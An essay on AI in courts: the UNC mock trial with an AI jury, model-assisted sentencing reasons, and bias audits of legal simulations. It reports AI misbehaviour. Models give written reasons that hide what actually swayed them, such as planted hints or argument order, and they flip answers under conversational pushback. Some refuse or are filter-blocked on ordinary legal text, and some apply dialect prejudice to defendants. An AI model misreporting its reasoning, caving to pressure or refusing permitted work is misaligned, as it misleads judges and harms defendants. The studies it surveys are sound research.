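On 24 October 2025, the University of North Carolina School of Law held a mock trial with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the jury. The school's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes the case, which Professor Joseph Kennedy based on one he had defended. The defendant, Henry Justus, a Black 17-year-old, stood behind a white student while another Black student demanded money. The victim said he would have tried to run if Justus hadn't been there. Justus testified that he never moved toward the victim and knew nothing about the robbery.

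Law students argued the case live without a script, and software converted their words to text for the models. At first, ChatGPT leaned toward conviction, Claude leaned toward acquittal, and Grok was undecided. After several rounds of discussion, all three voted not guilty because the prosecution had not proved that Justus shared the robber's intent. In the real case, the judge had quickly convicted the defendant, and an appeals court had upheld the conviction.

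No human jury heard either case, so the different outcomes don't show that AI jurors are more lenient than human ones. In Kalven and Zeisel's research, juries were more lenient than the judge would have been in 19% of trials and harsher in 3%, so a human jury might have acquitted Justus too. The models also had only a transcript, although the case depended partly on whether the way a large teenager stood and stared was threatening. A single run doesn't show whether the same three models would acquit again.

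Matthew Kotzen, a philosopher on the panel after the trial, noticed that models with a confidence of about 0.55 gave their position as undecided. He said that if that number meant a 55% chance of guilt, the standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt would require an acquittal. A model can apparently recite the standard correctly without applying it to its own estimate.

### The case for real AI jurors

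Andy Hessick, the school's interim dean, introduced the trial by pointing out that jurors have biases, take mental shortcuts and stop paying attention. Kennedy added that people can struggle to process all the information in long, detailed trials. A model can work through a long transcript quickly and cheaply. It also tends to give the same answer to the same case, whereas a human verdict depends partly on which twelve people serve.

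Because a model is consistent, using one to decide every case would repeat its mistakes in every court. The models in the sexual-assault experiment, for instance, almost never convicted when there was only one accuser. A human jury that misunderstands the evidence makes one bad decision, and the next jury consists of different people. Using several models would help less than expected, because they share many errors.

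Someone who wants AI jurors also has to decide whether they should predict human jurors or improve on them. Reeves and Yeykelis write that a good simulation should have imperfect attention and memory and the usual human biases. Hessick listed much the same shortcomings before asking what would happen without the human element. A perfect imitation of a jury would save money but repeat the jury's prejudices. A model without those prejudices would sometimes reach verdicts that no local jury would, so agreement with human verdicts couldn't be the only evidence that it was right.

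### Objections that would survive perfect prediction

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that even if a model could predict exactly what a jury would decide, accuracy would not be enough, because in a democracy the people who judge should be open to judgment in turn. A juror who convicts someone of theft lives under the same law and could one day be the defendant, but a model can't be sent to prison.

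One reply is that many jurors have almost no chance of facing the charge they are judging, such as a fraud that only a bank executive could commit. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's view can accommodate this if the law only has to apply to the juror, however unlikely the juror is to break it. Another reply is that the legislators who approved an AI jury would be subject to its verdicts. But they would have approved a procedure without hearing the case, so nobody who could be judged in turn would have found this defendant guilty. The objection is strongest when someone's liberty is at stake and much weaker in a contract dispute between two companies that both agreed to let a model decide.

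Replacing juries would also end a form of public participation. Even if a poll could predict an election perfectly, most people would still want to vote, because voting is how they exercise power. Jury service similarly lets ordinary people decide how the state uses its power to punish. Eisha Jain, a law professor on the North Carolina panel, wants jurors to draw on their own lives, for example by recalling how they made decisions at 15.

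Kennedy replies that most defendants never have a jury trial, because they accept a plea bargain. For them, the alternative to an AI trial may be no trial. This is a good argument for offering more trials, but not for removing people from the ones that already happen. It also leaves open whether the money would be better spent on more human juries.

Jain's other objection concerns jury nullification, in which jurors acquit someone they believe is guilty because they think the law or the prosecution is unjust. Jain doubts that a model would consider doing this. A perfect predictor would nullify whenever a real jury would have. But nullification limits the government's power only if the government doesn't control the jurors. Officials could change a model's instructions or replace it with a version that never nullifies, and prosecutors who could consult it in advance would know which unpopular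 charges they could bring without risking nullification.

An independent body could reduce this risk by running a fixed, published version of the model. Some people would be glad to lose jury nullification, because all-white juries in the segregated South used it to acquit white men who had killed Black people. Whether to keep nullification is a political decision, and a court that adopted an AI jury could make that decision without admitting it.

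Kennedy thinks AI should not replace jurors in criminal cases, because people want and need other people to judge them when their liberty is at stake. But he wonders whether the public might accept AI verdicts as legitimate after ten years of relying on AI for medical advice and companionship. Public acceptance would make AI juries easier to introduce, but it wouldn't address the objection that defendants have a right to human judgment even if most people would give it up.

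Letting each defendant choose would respect that right better, but the choice would have to be free. In plea bargaining, prosecutors already persuade defendants to give up a jury trial by offering a lighter sentence, and they could use the same offer to steer defendants toward a model.

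## Drafting and checking sentencing reasons

A court has to sentence everyone it convicts, including defendants who plead guilty. A judge or magistrate usually chooses the sentence and has to explain it. A language model could help with that work without deciding anything, a more modest use than replacing jurors. But a mistake in a well-written draft can still affect the sentence.

### What a sentencing decision contains

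In England and Wales, the Sentencing Act 2020 requires courts to judge the seriousness of an offence by the offender's culpability and the harm the offender caused, intended or could have foreseen. Courts must follow any relevant Sentencing Council guideline unless doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice. They must give their reasons in ordinary language.

Suppose a burglar breaks into a family's home at night and pleads guilty at the first opportunity. The harm and his culpability put the offence in a category with a starting point of 24 months and a range of 12 to 48. The judge raises the sentence to 36 months because children were in the house and the man has earlier convictions, then lowers it to 30 because he is the only carer for a disabled parent. The judge then takes off a third for the guilty plea, which leaves 20 months. Good reasons let the burglar, the family and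 an appeal court follow each step.

US federal judges work out an offence level from 1 to 43 and a category for the defendant's criminal history, and a table converts the two into a sentencing range in months. The range has been advisory since the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Booker* in 2005. Judges must still calculate the range correctly, consider the purposes of sentencing that Congress listed, and state reasons for the sentence.

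### Tasks for a model, and how each can fail

| Task | What can go wrong | How a judge could notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summarise the file | An allegation becomes a fact, or a psychiatric report disappears | Require a page reference for every fact and open those that affect the sentence |
| Check a draft for omissions | The model misses a factor, or counts one fact twice | Go through the guideline's own list of factors |
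| Work out the guideline range | The model starts from the wrong guideline, or takes off the plea discount twice | Look up the guideline and redo the arithmetic |
| Compare similar cases | A case doesn't exist, or resembles this one only in subject | Open every judgment and look for cases with much higher or lower sentences |
| Draft the reasons | The draft contains a finding the judge never made | Write the findings down first and compare |
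| Propose a term | The number pulls the judge towards it | Write down a provisional term before looking |

Omissions are harder to spot than invented facts because nothing in the summary points to what is missing. A court can estimate how often the software omits important facts by running it on old files in which staff have already marked them. A second model could also check the summaries, but it would need testing on the court's own law. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, which used Chinese cases, GPT-4o agreed with the legal experts less closely than Qwen3-32B did. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o was trained on less Chinese legal text.

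Soni, Murtaza and colleagues (2026) found in *Tasks over Application Manuals* that GPT-5, a 2025 model, usually got the guideline range wrong, even though this looks like the most mechanical task on the list. They gave the model the facts of 200 federal cases and access to the statutes and sentencing manuals. Of the four set-ups, the one that let the model browse the manuals with search tools produced the exact offence level most often, in 15.5% of cases. It also had the largest average error, at 3.0 levels, compared with 2.3 for the set-up with the smallest.

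For a defendant with little or no criminal record, an error of three levels could change the range from 37 to 46 months in prison (level 21, the median in the benchmark) to 51 to 63 months (level 24). Some of the disagreement with the reference answers may be legitimate, because each answer was the level that one side had proposed to the court, usually the government when its memorandum was available. But reviewers had checked that the documents supported each proposal, and it seems unlikely that more than four in five were wrong or open to dispute.

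Soni and colleagues also examined 25 of the failed calculations. In 16 of them, the first visible problem was a wrong guideline or a mistake in combining several offences. For example, two counts at levels 30 and 29 can combine to 32. Five left out something required, such as a mandatory reduction, and four stopped early. A wrong guideline is easy to miss because every later step can follow correctly from it, so a judge should check which guideline the model chose before reading the rest. Newer models may do much better, but ordinary software can already do the arithmetic once a judge has chosen the guideline and made the findings.

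In one of the set-ups, the text of a criminal statute triggered the provider's content filter in 35 of the 200 cases and the model returned nothing, a failure that a judge would notice.

Descriptions of people can also affect a draft. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested models for deference to prestige and for the virtuous victim effect, a tendency to see people as more moral because someone has wronged them. The models showed some biases modestly less than people do, but they showed a stronger virtuous victim effect. Results varied between models and between runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes refused to answer. Court staff could test whether praise of the victim affected a draft by removing the praise from the file and generating the draft again.

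Proposing a term is the riskiest help a model can give a judge, because the judge may not realise that it had any effect. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reports that 86% of the participants in an Anthropic study followed Claude's advice, but only a small fraction acknowledged that it had played a part in their decision. Some would presumably have made the same choice unaided, so Claude presumably swayed fewer than 86%. Judges can't correct for an influence they don't notice, so writing down a provisional term before seeing the model's is a better safeguard than resolving to be careful.

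### Rules against sympathy

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o decides cases as judges do. It repeated an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run with 31 US federal judges, who decided a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case. The experiment varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically or unsympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy didn't. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did.

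The judges were split across four versions of the appeal, with only about eight for each, so the human result is imprecise. The experiment also can't show whether the judges or GPT-4o decided better, because it measured what influenced the decisions and not whether they were correct. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran (2025) edited, suggests that experienced judges know when strictly following precedent would be unjust. A critic could reply that a war criminal's pleasant manner has no bearing on a point of law, and that GPT-4o was right to ignore it.

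Sentencing differs from such an appeal because the law makes many sympathetic facts relevant. Remorse and caring duties can reduce a sentence in England and Wales, so a model that follows rules strictly might give them full weight when a guideline lists them. The greater risk is that it will give no weight to a hardship that no guideline mentions. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and explicitly told it to consider sympathy, it mentioned the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant.

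Later experiments have found much the same in other models. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described a test where decision-makers had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied to a case. The models applied the rules consistently and without error, while human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to decide by justice disregarded the law, whereas humans balanced the two. Asking the models to predict judges' decisions instead of making their own reduced this rigidity somewhat.

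The same difficulty appears when a model has to balance moral principles. For *Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025), three OpenAI models answered 41 versions of the trolley problem and similar dilemmas, which people had answered in earlier research. The models were substantially more willing than people to sacrifice one person to save several. Engel and colleagues then tried to correct this mismatch, which they call realignment, by telling the models which principle to apply:

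- GPT-3.5 responded to the instructions but often refused to decide.
- GPT-4 essentially ignored an instruction not to trade lives against each other.
- GPT-o3-mini followed that instruction, but wouldn't balance the two principles when told to.

All three models are now old, and no court would ask a model about trolley problems. The last result is still relevant to sentencing because English law lists five purposes for a sentence, including punishment, rehabilitation and public protection, and leaves the judge to weigh them. A judge can test a model by asking for a prison term under each purpose alone and then under all five together. If the combined answer nearly always equals one of the separate answers, the model probably isn't weighing the purposes against each other.

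### How far a skilled advocate can sway a model

The Irish Times reported in June 2026 that AI judges can be "very persuadable" (*Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI*). *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), the research behind the report, used 15 appeals on which real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model set-ups acted as the judge. Two different models always argued the opposing sides.

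Each advocate argued a randomly chosen side, so each would have won about half the time if the quality of advocacy made no difference. The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest faced the weakest, the figure ranged from 63% to more than 90%.

A court should want some of this, since there is no point in hearing arguments that can't change the outcome. Suttle and Lillis found signs that the content of the arguments mattered. When an advocate model argued against a copy of itself, the copy that had received a summary of the real lawyers' arguments won more often in all eight tests, though usually by a small margin. But the model judges also found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of two law graduates ranked it last. The graduates are a weak benchmark, since they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs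 of arguments. No human judges decided the same cases, so the study shows that models respond to advocacy but can't show whether they respond more than judges do.

The order of the arguments is a clearer problem, because it has no legal relevance. Reversing it changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. Some of those changes are due to chance. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, at its higher reasoning setting, repeatedly received only the facts, it gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two identical runs should disagree at most about 6% of the time. But reversing the order changed 18% of its decisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's decisions changed 11% of the time, which its ordinary variation could explain.

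GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning, the set-up with the 58% figure, was also the least persuadable of the 20 set-ups. A court shouldn't choose a model for low persuadability alone, because a judge who decided by flipping a coin would be impossible to persuade but would change the result half the time. The court should also run each case in both orders.

A judge who objects to Claude's draft and sees it change its answer learns little about whether the objection was right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer 55% of the time when an argument against its decision came as a reply, but only 11% of the time when it received the facts and the same kind of argument in a new session. GPT-5.1, by contrast, was slightly more likely to change its answer in the new session. A better check is to put the question again in a new session without revealing who holds which view.

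The researchers told Scottish Legal News, in *Study*, that AI decision-makers could favour parties with better lawyers or better AI tools. At a sentencing hearing, that would usually hurt a defendant without a lawyer, because only the prosecution's account would be polished.

### Why the written reasons may not explain the sentence

If a model writes "20 months" before its reasons, the reasons can't have produced the number. Putting the reasons first lets them influence the number, but they may still leave out something that mattered. Suppose the model proposes 20 months for the burglar when it reads the defence submission first, and 26 when it reads the prosecution's first. Both drafts might discuss the children and the disabled parent equally carefully, but neither would mention that the order of the documents changed the sentence.

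Suttle and Lillis must have collected real examples of this, since a model that changes its decision when the order changes will rarely give the order as its reason. They also noticed that the winner a model named occasionally contradicted the reasoning just before it. Katz and Zamir found that requiring reasons had little effect on what models decided, unlike what they found in humans. The models may have produced reasons to fit a decision they would have given anyway, or they may have already considered the same points.

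In direct tests, researchers plant a clue and check whether the model mentions using it. Anthropic researchers did this in 2025 by adding hints to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested models that evaluate answers, sometimes after showing them a misleading label. The models hardly moved towards the wrong label with the simplest prompt, but with another prompt a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored close to the maximum on a measure of following it. A prosecutor's recommended term in the file could act as such a label, and the model might then write reasons to fit it.

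Human judges don't always know or disclose what influenced their decisions either, as Posner said in his lecture contrasting the official story of judging with how judges actually decide. An appeal court asks whether the reasons justify the sentence, not what went through the judge's mind, so one could argue that hidden causes don't matter. But a model could add six months for an unstated factor in every court that uses it, and each set of reasons could survive an appeal.

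Explanations may also discourage the appeals that would expose a pattern. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, researchers at University College Dublin found that explaining how an AI reaches decisions increased people's trust in an unfavourable ruling and made them less likely to intend to appeal. This is a benefit if the explanation is accurate, but if it isn't, defendants may accept sentences they should have challenged.

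A court can check a model's reasons by changing the facts of the case. If the draft gives a burglar a shorter term because he has a disabled parent, removing that fact should raise the proposed term. Changing his name or neighbourhood should not affect the term, and if it does, the model may have a racial bias that doesn't appear in its reasons. Each version needs several runs.

### What courts allow

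The judiciary of England and Wales published guidance on AI for judges in December 2023 and revised it in 2025. The guidance allows judges to use AI to summarise text if they check the result, but recommends against using it for legal research or analysis. Judges remain personally responsible for anything they issue in their name and must not enter private information into a public chatbot. They generally don't have to disclose how they prepared a judgment, so a defendant may never learn that a model drafted part of it. Engel and colleagues mention that Lord Justice Birss of the Court of Appeal openly called ChatGPT "jolly useful" after having it summarise an area of law.

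The European Union's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if a court uses it to help research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case. A system that drafts reasons or proposes a term would normally be high-risk. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, are not. According to the Act's preamble, a human must make the final decision. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The Act originally applied these duties to court systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until December 2027 at the latest. A court planning to buy such a system should check the date in the current text.

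Courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak began using software in 2020 that recommends sentences for certain offences, including drug possession, and magistrates can depart from its recommendations. China's Supreme People's Court encourages judges to use AI as an aid, but its 2022 opinion forbids AI from deciding cases in their place. Neither approach prevents a judge from adopting a recommended sentence without much thought. A rule that the judge must decide is hard to enforce unless the court records what the software proposed and how often judges departed from it.

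### Should sentences follow lay views of desert?

A judge could use a model that predicted lay judgments well to estimate what sentence the public would think fair. The case for considering that estimate rests on an argument that Paul Robinson, a law professor, and John Darley, a psychologist, have made since the 1990s. They argue that most people obey the law less from fear of prison than because they want to do right and keep the respect of people they know. The criminal law can strengthen those motives only if people trust it to punish the right people by the right amount. Sentences that seem unjust weaken that trust, and people then become less willing to report crimes, testify or accept that unfamiliar conduct is wrong because the law forbids it. They conclude that even a government that cares only about reducing crime should set sentences by the community's shared sense of what offenders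 deserve.

The argument relies on factual assumptions that could be false. Few people know what sentence a typical burglar receives, so an unpopular sentence may do little damage unless it reaches the news. People also agree more on how crimes rank than on how much to punish them, so lay views can support punishing robbery more than burglary but are a poor guide to whether a particular burglar should serve 20 months or 26.

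Critics worry about penal populism, in which politicians raise sentences to win votes. If the law is meant to follow public opinion, a government can claim that the public wants every increase. Robinson and Darley's best reply is that the law should follow people's judgments of detailed cases, not their answers to general polls. People who say courts are too lenient often choose sentences similar to or lower than the courts' once they have read the facts. Robinson has used this kind of evidence to argue against harsh laws, including those that impose very long sentences for a third offence.

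That reply depends on someone doing the research carefully, and language models make that work easier to avoid. Cummins found that defensible choices of set-up can change a simulation's results widely, so a minister who wanted longer sentences could probably find a prompt that supported them. Even honest researchers would have to decide which lay judgments count. People add more punishment for a death when they read about one careless farmer than when they compare her with a luckier one, and Robinson and Darley's argument doesn't settle which judgment is the community's real view.

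The other objection is that offenders who do the same thing should receive the same sentence. Lay judgments can depend on how likeable the victim is or what the defendant looks like, and they may differ between a city and the countryside. A national average would remove the local differences, but it would keep any prejudice that most people share. A model that adds its own errors makes this worse.

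Lay views would do less harm in a sentencing commission than in a courtroom. A commission could ask real people about types of offence, leave race and other irrelevant traits out of the vignettes, publish the results, and reject any views it considered unjust. Judges would then apply the resulting guideline to everyone. Engel and colleagues accept that the law may have good reason to differ from popular opinion, but they argue that democratically legitimate bodies, not the designers of a language model, should decide when it differs. A judge who adjusts one burglar's sentence to match a model's estimate of public feeling bypasses such a body.

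## Whose judgments the model reproduces

A model's estimate of public feeling can be unfair in several ways. The model might convict one defendant more readily than another because the two speak differently. It might predict the views of white graduates better than those of other people. A model that predicted everybody perfectly would also predict their prejudices, so its users have to decide whether they want those prejudices in the output. A test for one of these problems can miss the others. For instance, a model that never responds to race would pass a test of whether it treats Black and white defendants alike, but it would poorly predict the judgments of jurors who treat them differently.

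### How models treat different defendants

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, for prejudice against speakers of African American English. It used tweets in this dialect and in Standard American English, many of them matched in meaning. One matched pair begins "I be so happy" and "I am so happy." Each prompt presented a tweet as a defendant's words, with no other evidence and no mention of race.

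When the speaker in the prompt was accused of an unspecified crime, the models convicted 68.7% of the time for African American English and 62.1% for Standard American English. When the speaker had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over a life sentence 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English. Yet when the researchers asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the adjectives it favoured most were all positive.

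No court would convict someone because of a tweet, and a model's choice between two words is weak evidence of how it would weigh a full case. The experiment also had no human jurors for comparison. People do judge speakers by dialect, however. In a 2022 experiment by King and others, which Hofmann and colleagues cite, a Black speaker giving an alibi seemed more criminal and less trustworthy when using African American English.

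Nobody appears to have repeated the verdict experiment on current models. The nearest evidence concerns hiring and character, and the results depend on whether a name or a dialect signals race. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of job applicants who differed only in their names. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, by changing the names on job applications, loan applications and medical cases. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

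Dialect still makes a large difference to how models judge people. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models, including GPT-5, the same short texts in two dialects. When the text was in African American English, the models judged the writer hireable 31 points less often and intelligent 18 points less often, and all 19 were more likely to detect anger. When a name signalled race instead, the same models rated Black people slightly more hireable than white people, by 3 points on average.

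Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest for auditors to find. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) likewise argues that training gets a model to state the unbiased answer but doesn't remove the underlying association. A lawyer who swaps "Emily" for "Lakisha" and sees no change in the model's answer therefore hasn't shown that the model will treat a Black defendant's police interview fairly. The interview transcript may also contain errors. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, cite research from 2019 in which official transcribers misrecorded testimony in African American English often enough to distort the record.

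In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) had 16 models set prison terms for cases drawn from 1,100 Chinese judgments, changing one of 65 attributes at a time. Where the effects were significant, female defendants generally received shorter terms, and rural household registration tended to lengthen terms. Earlier research had found both patterns in human decisions. Newer models were no fairer than older ones, but all the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and most were small or medium-sized. Bias can also disadvantage a group one might not expect. In Sun and colleagues' sexual-assault trial, the models, like human mock jurors, were harsher on white defendants.

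### Whose views a simulated juror expresses

A researcher who wants a diverse simulated jury usually gives each juror a persona. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, tested whether giving a model the persona of someone from a particular group makes it answer as members of that group do. They ran studies with 3,200 people, covering 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models from 2023 then answered with matching personas.

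When models were asked to answer as a white person, a non-binary person or a person with impaired vision, their descriptions of life in that group were mostly closer to outsiders' imitations than to the group's own answers. Answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that its views came "more in the sounds, words, and feelings described to me" than in images. Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to the training text, where people rarely state their own identity, so a phrase like "a blind person" often comes from someone who can see.

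The models' answers also varied less than those of real group members. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the pretraining objective, which rewards a model for making the actual next word more probable. That explanation seems incomplete. If 70% of a group's texts express one opinion and 30% another, a model scores best by assigning them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, which would preserve the disagreement. Training on human feedback may explain more of the lost variation.

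Raising the temperature reduced the flattening but didn't remove it. Using a name such as "Darnell Pierre" instead of "a Black man" often brought answers closer to those of real Black participants. On narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive, the real groups differed little from one another, as did the personas, and the models' answers no longer resembled those of outsiders. Blame ratings may be more like these tasks. The danger is probably greater when a lawyer asks a simulated Black juror why she distrusts a police witness, because the answer may be what other people imagine a Black juror would say.

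Language models can caricature political groups in a similar way. Wu's simulated conservatives gave harsher verdicts than the simulated liberals, but the profiles used to simulate them already included hints about how each juror would think.

A model without a persona doesn't represent everyone equally either. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which models' political opinions overrepresented those of wealthy, young and liberal people in Western countries. Patel and colleagues found that models' answers about reasonable amounts were slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated people. The two results differ on age, so a researcher can't assume that one group is always the best represented.

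Researchers can see whose judgments a model reproduces best by calculating its error separately for each group. Suppose a model's predictions differ from graduates' blame ratings by 0.5 points on average and from other people's by 0.9. If three quarters of the human sample are graduates, the overall error is 0.6, but the error for a jury with few graduates would be closer to 0.9.

### Countries and languages

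*LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) argues that models favour Western values because their training data are mostly English and Western. There is little direct evidence on whether this makes them worse at predicting blame outside the West. One reason for concern is that the side-effect effect was strong in Manhattan and Germany but absent among Iranian students who read new stories. If the 2023 models that showed the effect most strongly in English gave the same answers about the Iranian stories, they would predict an effect that those students didn't show.

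Nobody has tested the models on those stories, and a good test would separate the effect of the prompt's language from the effect of the persona's country. A researcher could give a model each story in Persian and in English, with an Iranian persona and with an American one, and compare all four sets of answers with those of people in both countries. If only the language matters, adding "you are Iranian" to an English prompt won't bring the model's answers closer to those of Iranians.

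A locally made model may not solve the problem. When Hu and colleagues tested models on Chinese cases, those from China were no fairer overall than those from the United States. However, the test measured bias in sentencing, not how well a model predicts the judgments of Chinese lay people.

Prejudices about defendants also differ by country in ways that an American test would miss. Abdullah and Orji measured which adjectives ten open-weight models associated with speakers of four kinds of English. The models associated both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than Standard American English. Nigerian Standard English, the variety used in schools and offices, was associated with more favorable adjectives than Standard American English when the speaker was a prospective tenant, but with less favorable ones as the relationship became more personal. A language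 model translated the sentences into the Nigerian varieties, so they may exaggerate features of Nigerian writing, though two native speakers checked them.

### Should a model reproduce a bias?

If jurors convict more readily because of a defendant's dialect, an accurate prediction of their verdicts has to include that effect. A model trained to ignore dialect will predict those jurors worse. Anthis and colleagues make the same point about opinions. If English people hold a mistaken view of the French, an accurate simulation of them should express that view.

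*To Mask or to Mirror* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) measured this conflict with 748 people. Groups of four, half of them men, discussed a survival exercise and elected a leader to complete a task for the group. When names and genders were visible, the groups elected men 64% of the time, although men and women did the task equally well. The researchers then gave each person's profile and the group's real discussion to small models available in April 2025 and had the models vote.

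The Gemini and GPT models reproduced much of the pattern in people's choices, including the tendency to pass over the best candidate. Claude Haiku 3.5 chose better leaders but matched the human groups' choices less well. The gap between the elected leader's performance and the best candidate's was 15% for people and 2% for Claude. Gemini would therefore be more useful for predicting an election, though Claude's choices would be better for hiring a manager.

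Hu and colleagues report a similar conflict in sentencing, where the models that predicted real sentences more accurately also showed more bias. They suggest that a model learns the courts' prejudices along with their decisions. But they measure bias by counting how many attributes have a statistically significant effect, and any effect is easier to detect when a model's answers vary less at random. The more accurate models may therefore give more consistent answers without being more biased. Even these models predicted sentences poorly, and the average error across all the models was more than five years.

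One way around the dilemma is to ask the model to forecast other people's decisions instead of making its own. A psychologist can predict a prejudice without sharing it, and a model might do the same. This doesn't always work, though. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, it still treated sympathy for the defendant as irrelevant. Safety training might also make a model less likely to write that jurors will treat a Black defendant worse. A user can check whether forecasting works by asking for a verdict in some sessions and a forecast of jurors' verdicts in others, then comparing both with human data.

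*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) compared the choices of simulated people with six patterns from published research. The biases all ran in the expected direction but were often larger than in real people. The paper argues that developers should remove any bias that doesn't match real behaviour, because it is harmful and inaccurate. Whether to keep a realistic bias depends on what the model is for.

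A researcher usually needs the model to reproduce people's biases. Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether a new jury instruction reduces the effect of dialect on jurors' judgments. If the model doesn't respond to dialect, the instruction has no effect to reduce, so a useful instruction would look worthless in the simulation. The researcher should report the result as a prediction about people, not as a recommendation.

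A defence lawyer also needs to predict jurors' prejudice, in order to counter it. A lawyer who expects jurors to distrust a client's dialect can look for other evidence that supports the alibi or ask the judge for an instruction. The model also has to get the size of the bias right, because if it exaggerates the bias, the lawyer may keep a convincing client off the witness stand or advise a guilty plea that the client doesn't need. The prediction doesn't give the lawyer the right to remove jurors because of their race or sex.

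A court that uses a model to draft reasons or propose a sentence should want dialect and race to have no effect on the output, however strongly the public responds to them. Matching human decisions does not justify the output when those decisions are unlawful. A court could still use a prediction of bias as a warning. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* suggests that software could flag a decision that departs from the usual pattern in a way that suggests bias, so that the judge can reconsider it before passing sentence.

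### An audit that changes one attribute at a time

All three users can run the same test and judge the result by different standards:

1. Choose one attribute, and find or collect human verdicts on both versions of the case.
2. Change only that attribute. Use many names or statements for each group, and pair each of them with every case.
3. Run each version many times in separate sessions, in the format that the real task will use.
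4. Subtract the conviction rate, or the average sentence, for one version from that for the other.
5. Do the same with the human answers, and compare the two differences, with a margin of error.

The numbers in this example are invented. A man accused of burglary gives the same alibi in two versions, one in African American English and one in Standard American English. For each version, 1,000 mock jurors and 1,000 runs of each model give a verdict.

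| Respondent | Convictions, African American English | Convictions, Standard American English | Effect of dialect | Model's effect minus people's (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 56% | 48% | 8 points | |
| Model A | 71% | 51% | 20 points | 12 (6 to 18) |
| Model B | 52% | 52% | 0 points | −8 (−14 to −2) |
| Model C | 33% | 25% | 8 points | 0 (−6 to 6) |

Model C is the best choice for the researcher and the defence lawyer, although they would have to correct for its conviction rate, which is 23 points too low in both versions. Based on its interval, its true effect could also differ from people's by up to 6 points. The lawyer would be far too pessimistic about the client's dialect using Model A and would miss the problem using Model B. Only Model B passes the court's test, and only for this attribute.

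Model B may have passed only because it ignores the defendant's words, rather than because it treats dialects equally. That would be the case if it still convicts 52% of the time after the alibi is changed to a full confession. Vohra and Ravikiran ran a related check on their statistics by adding artificial disparities of known size to the results. Their analysis reliably recovered the large disparities but not the smallest, so auditors who find no disparity should report how small a disparity they could have detected.

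The number of human participants matters as much as the number of runs. With 200 mock jurors per version, the human effect of 8 points would have a margin of error of nearly 10, so the researcher couldn't tell whether people were biased. The intervals in the table also assume that the answers are independent. If all 1,000 runs used the same 20 pairs of statements, the researcher should calculate the margin by resampling whole pairs, as Gao and colleagues did with job postings.

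Anthis and colleagues cite research in which Americans assumed that people with names common among African Americans were poorer and more likely to have a criminal record. Both versions of the case should therefore state the defendant's job and record, or swapping the names will change more than race. The names being compared should also appear with the same cases. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side tests, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale, but the two groups had different applications. When the researchers matched the applications, the difference fell to 0.01.

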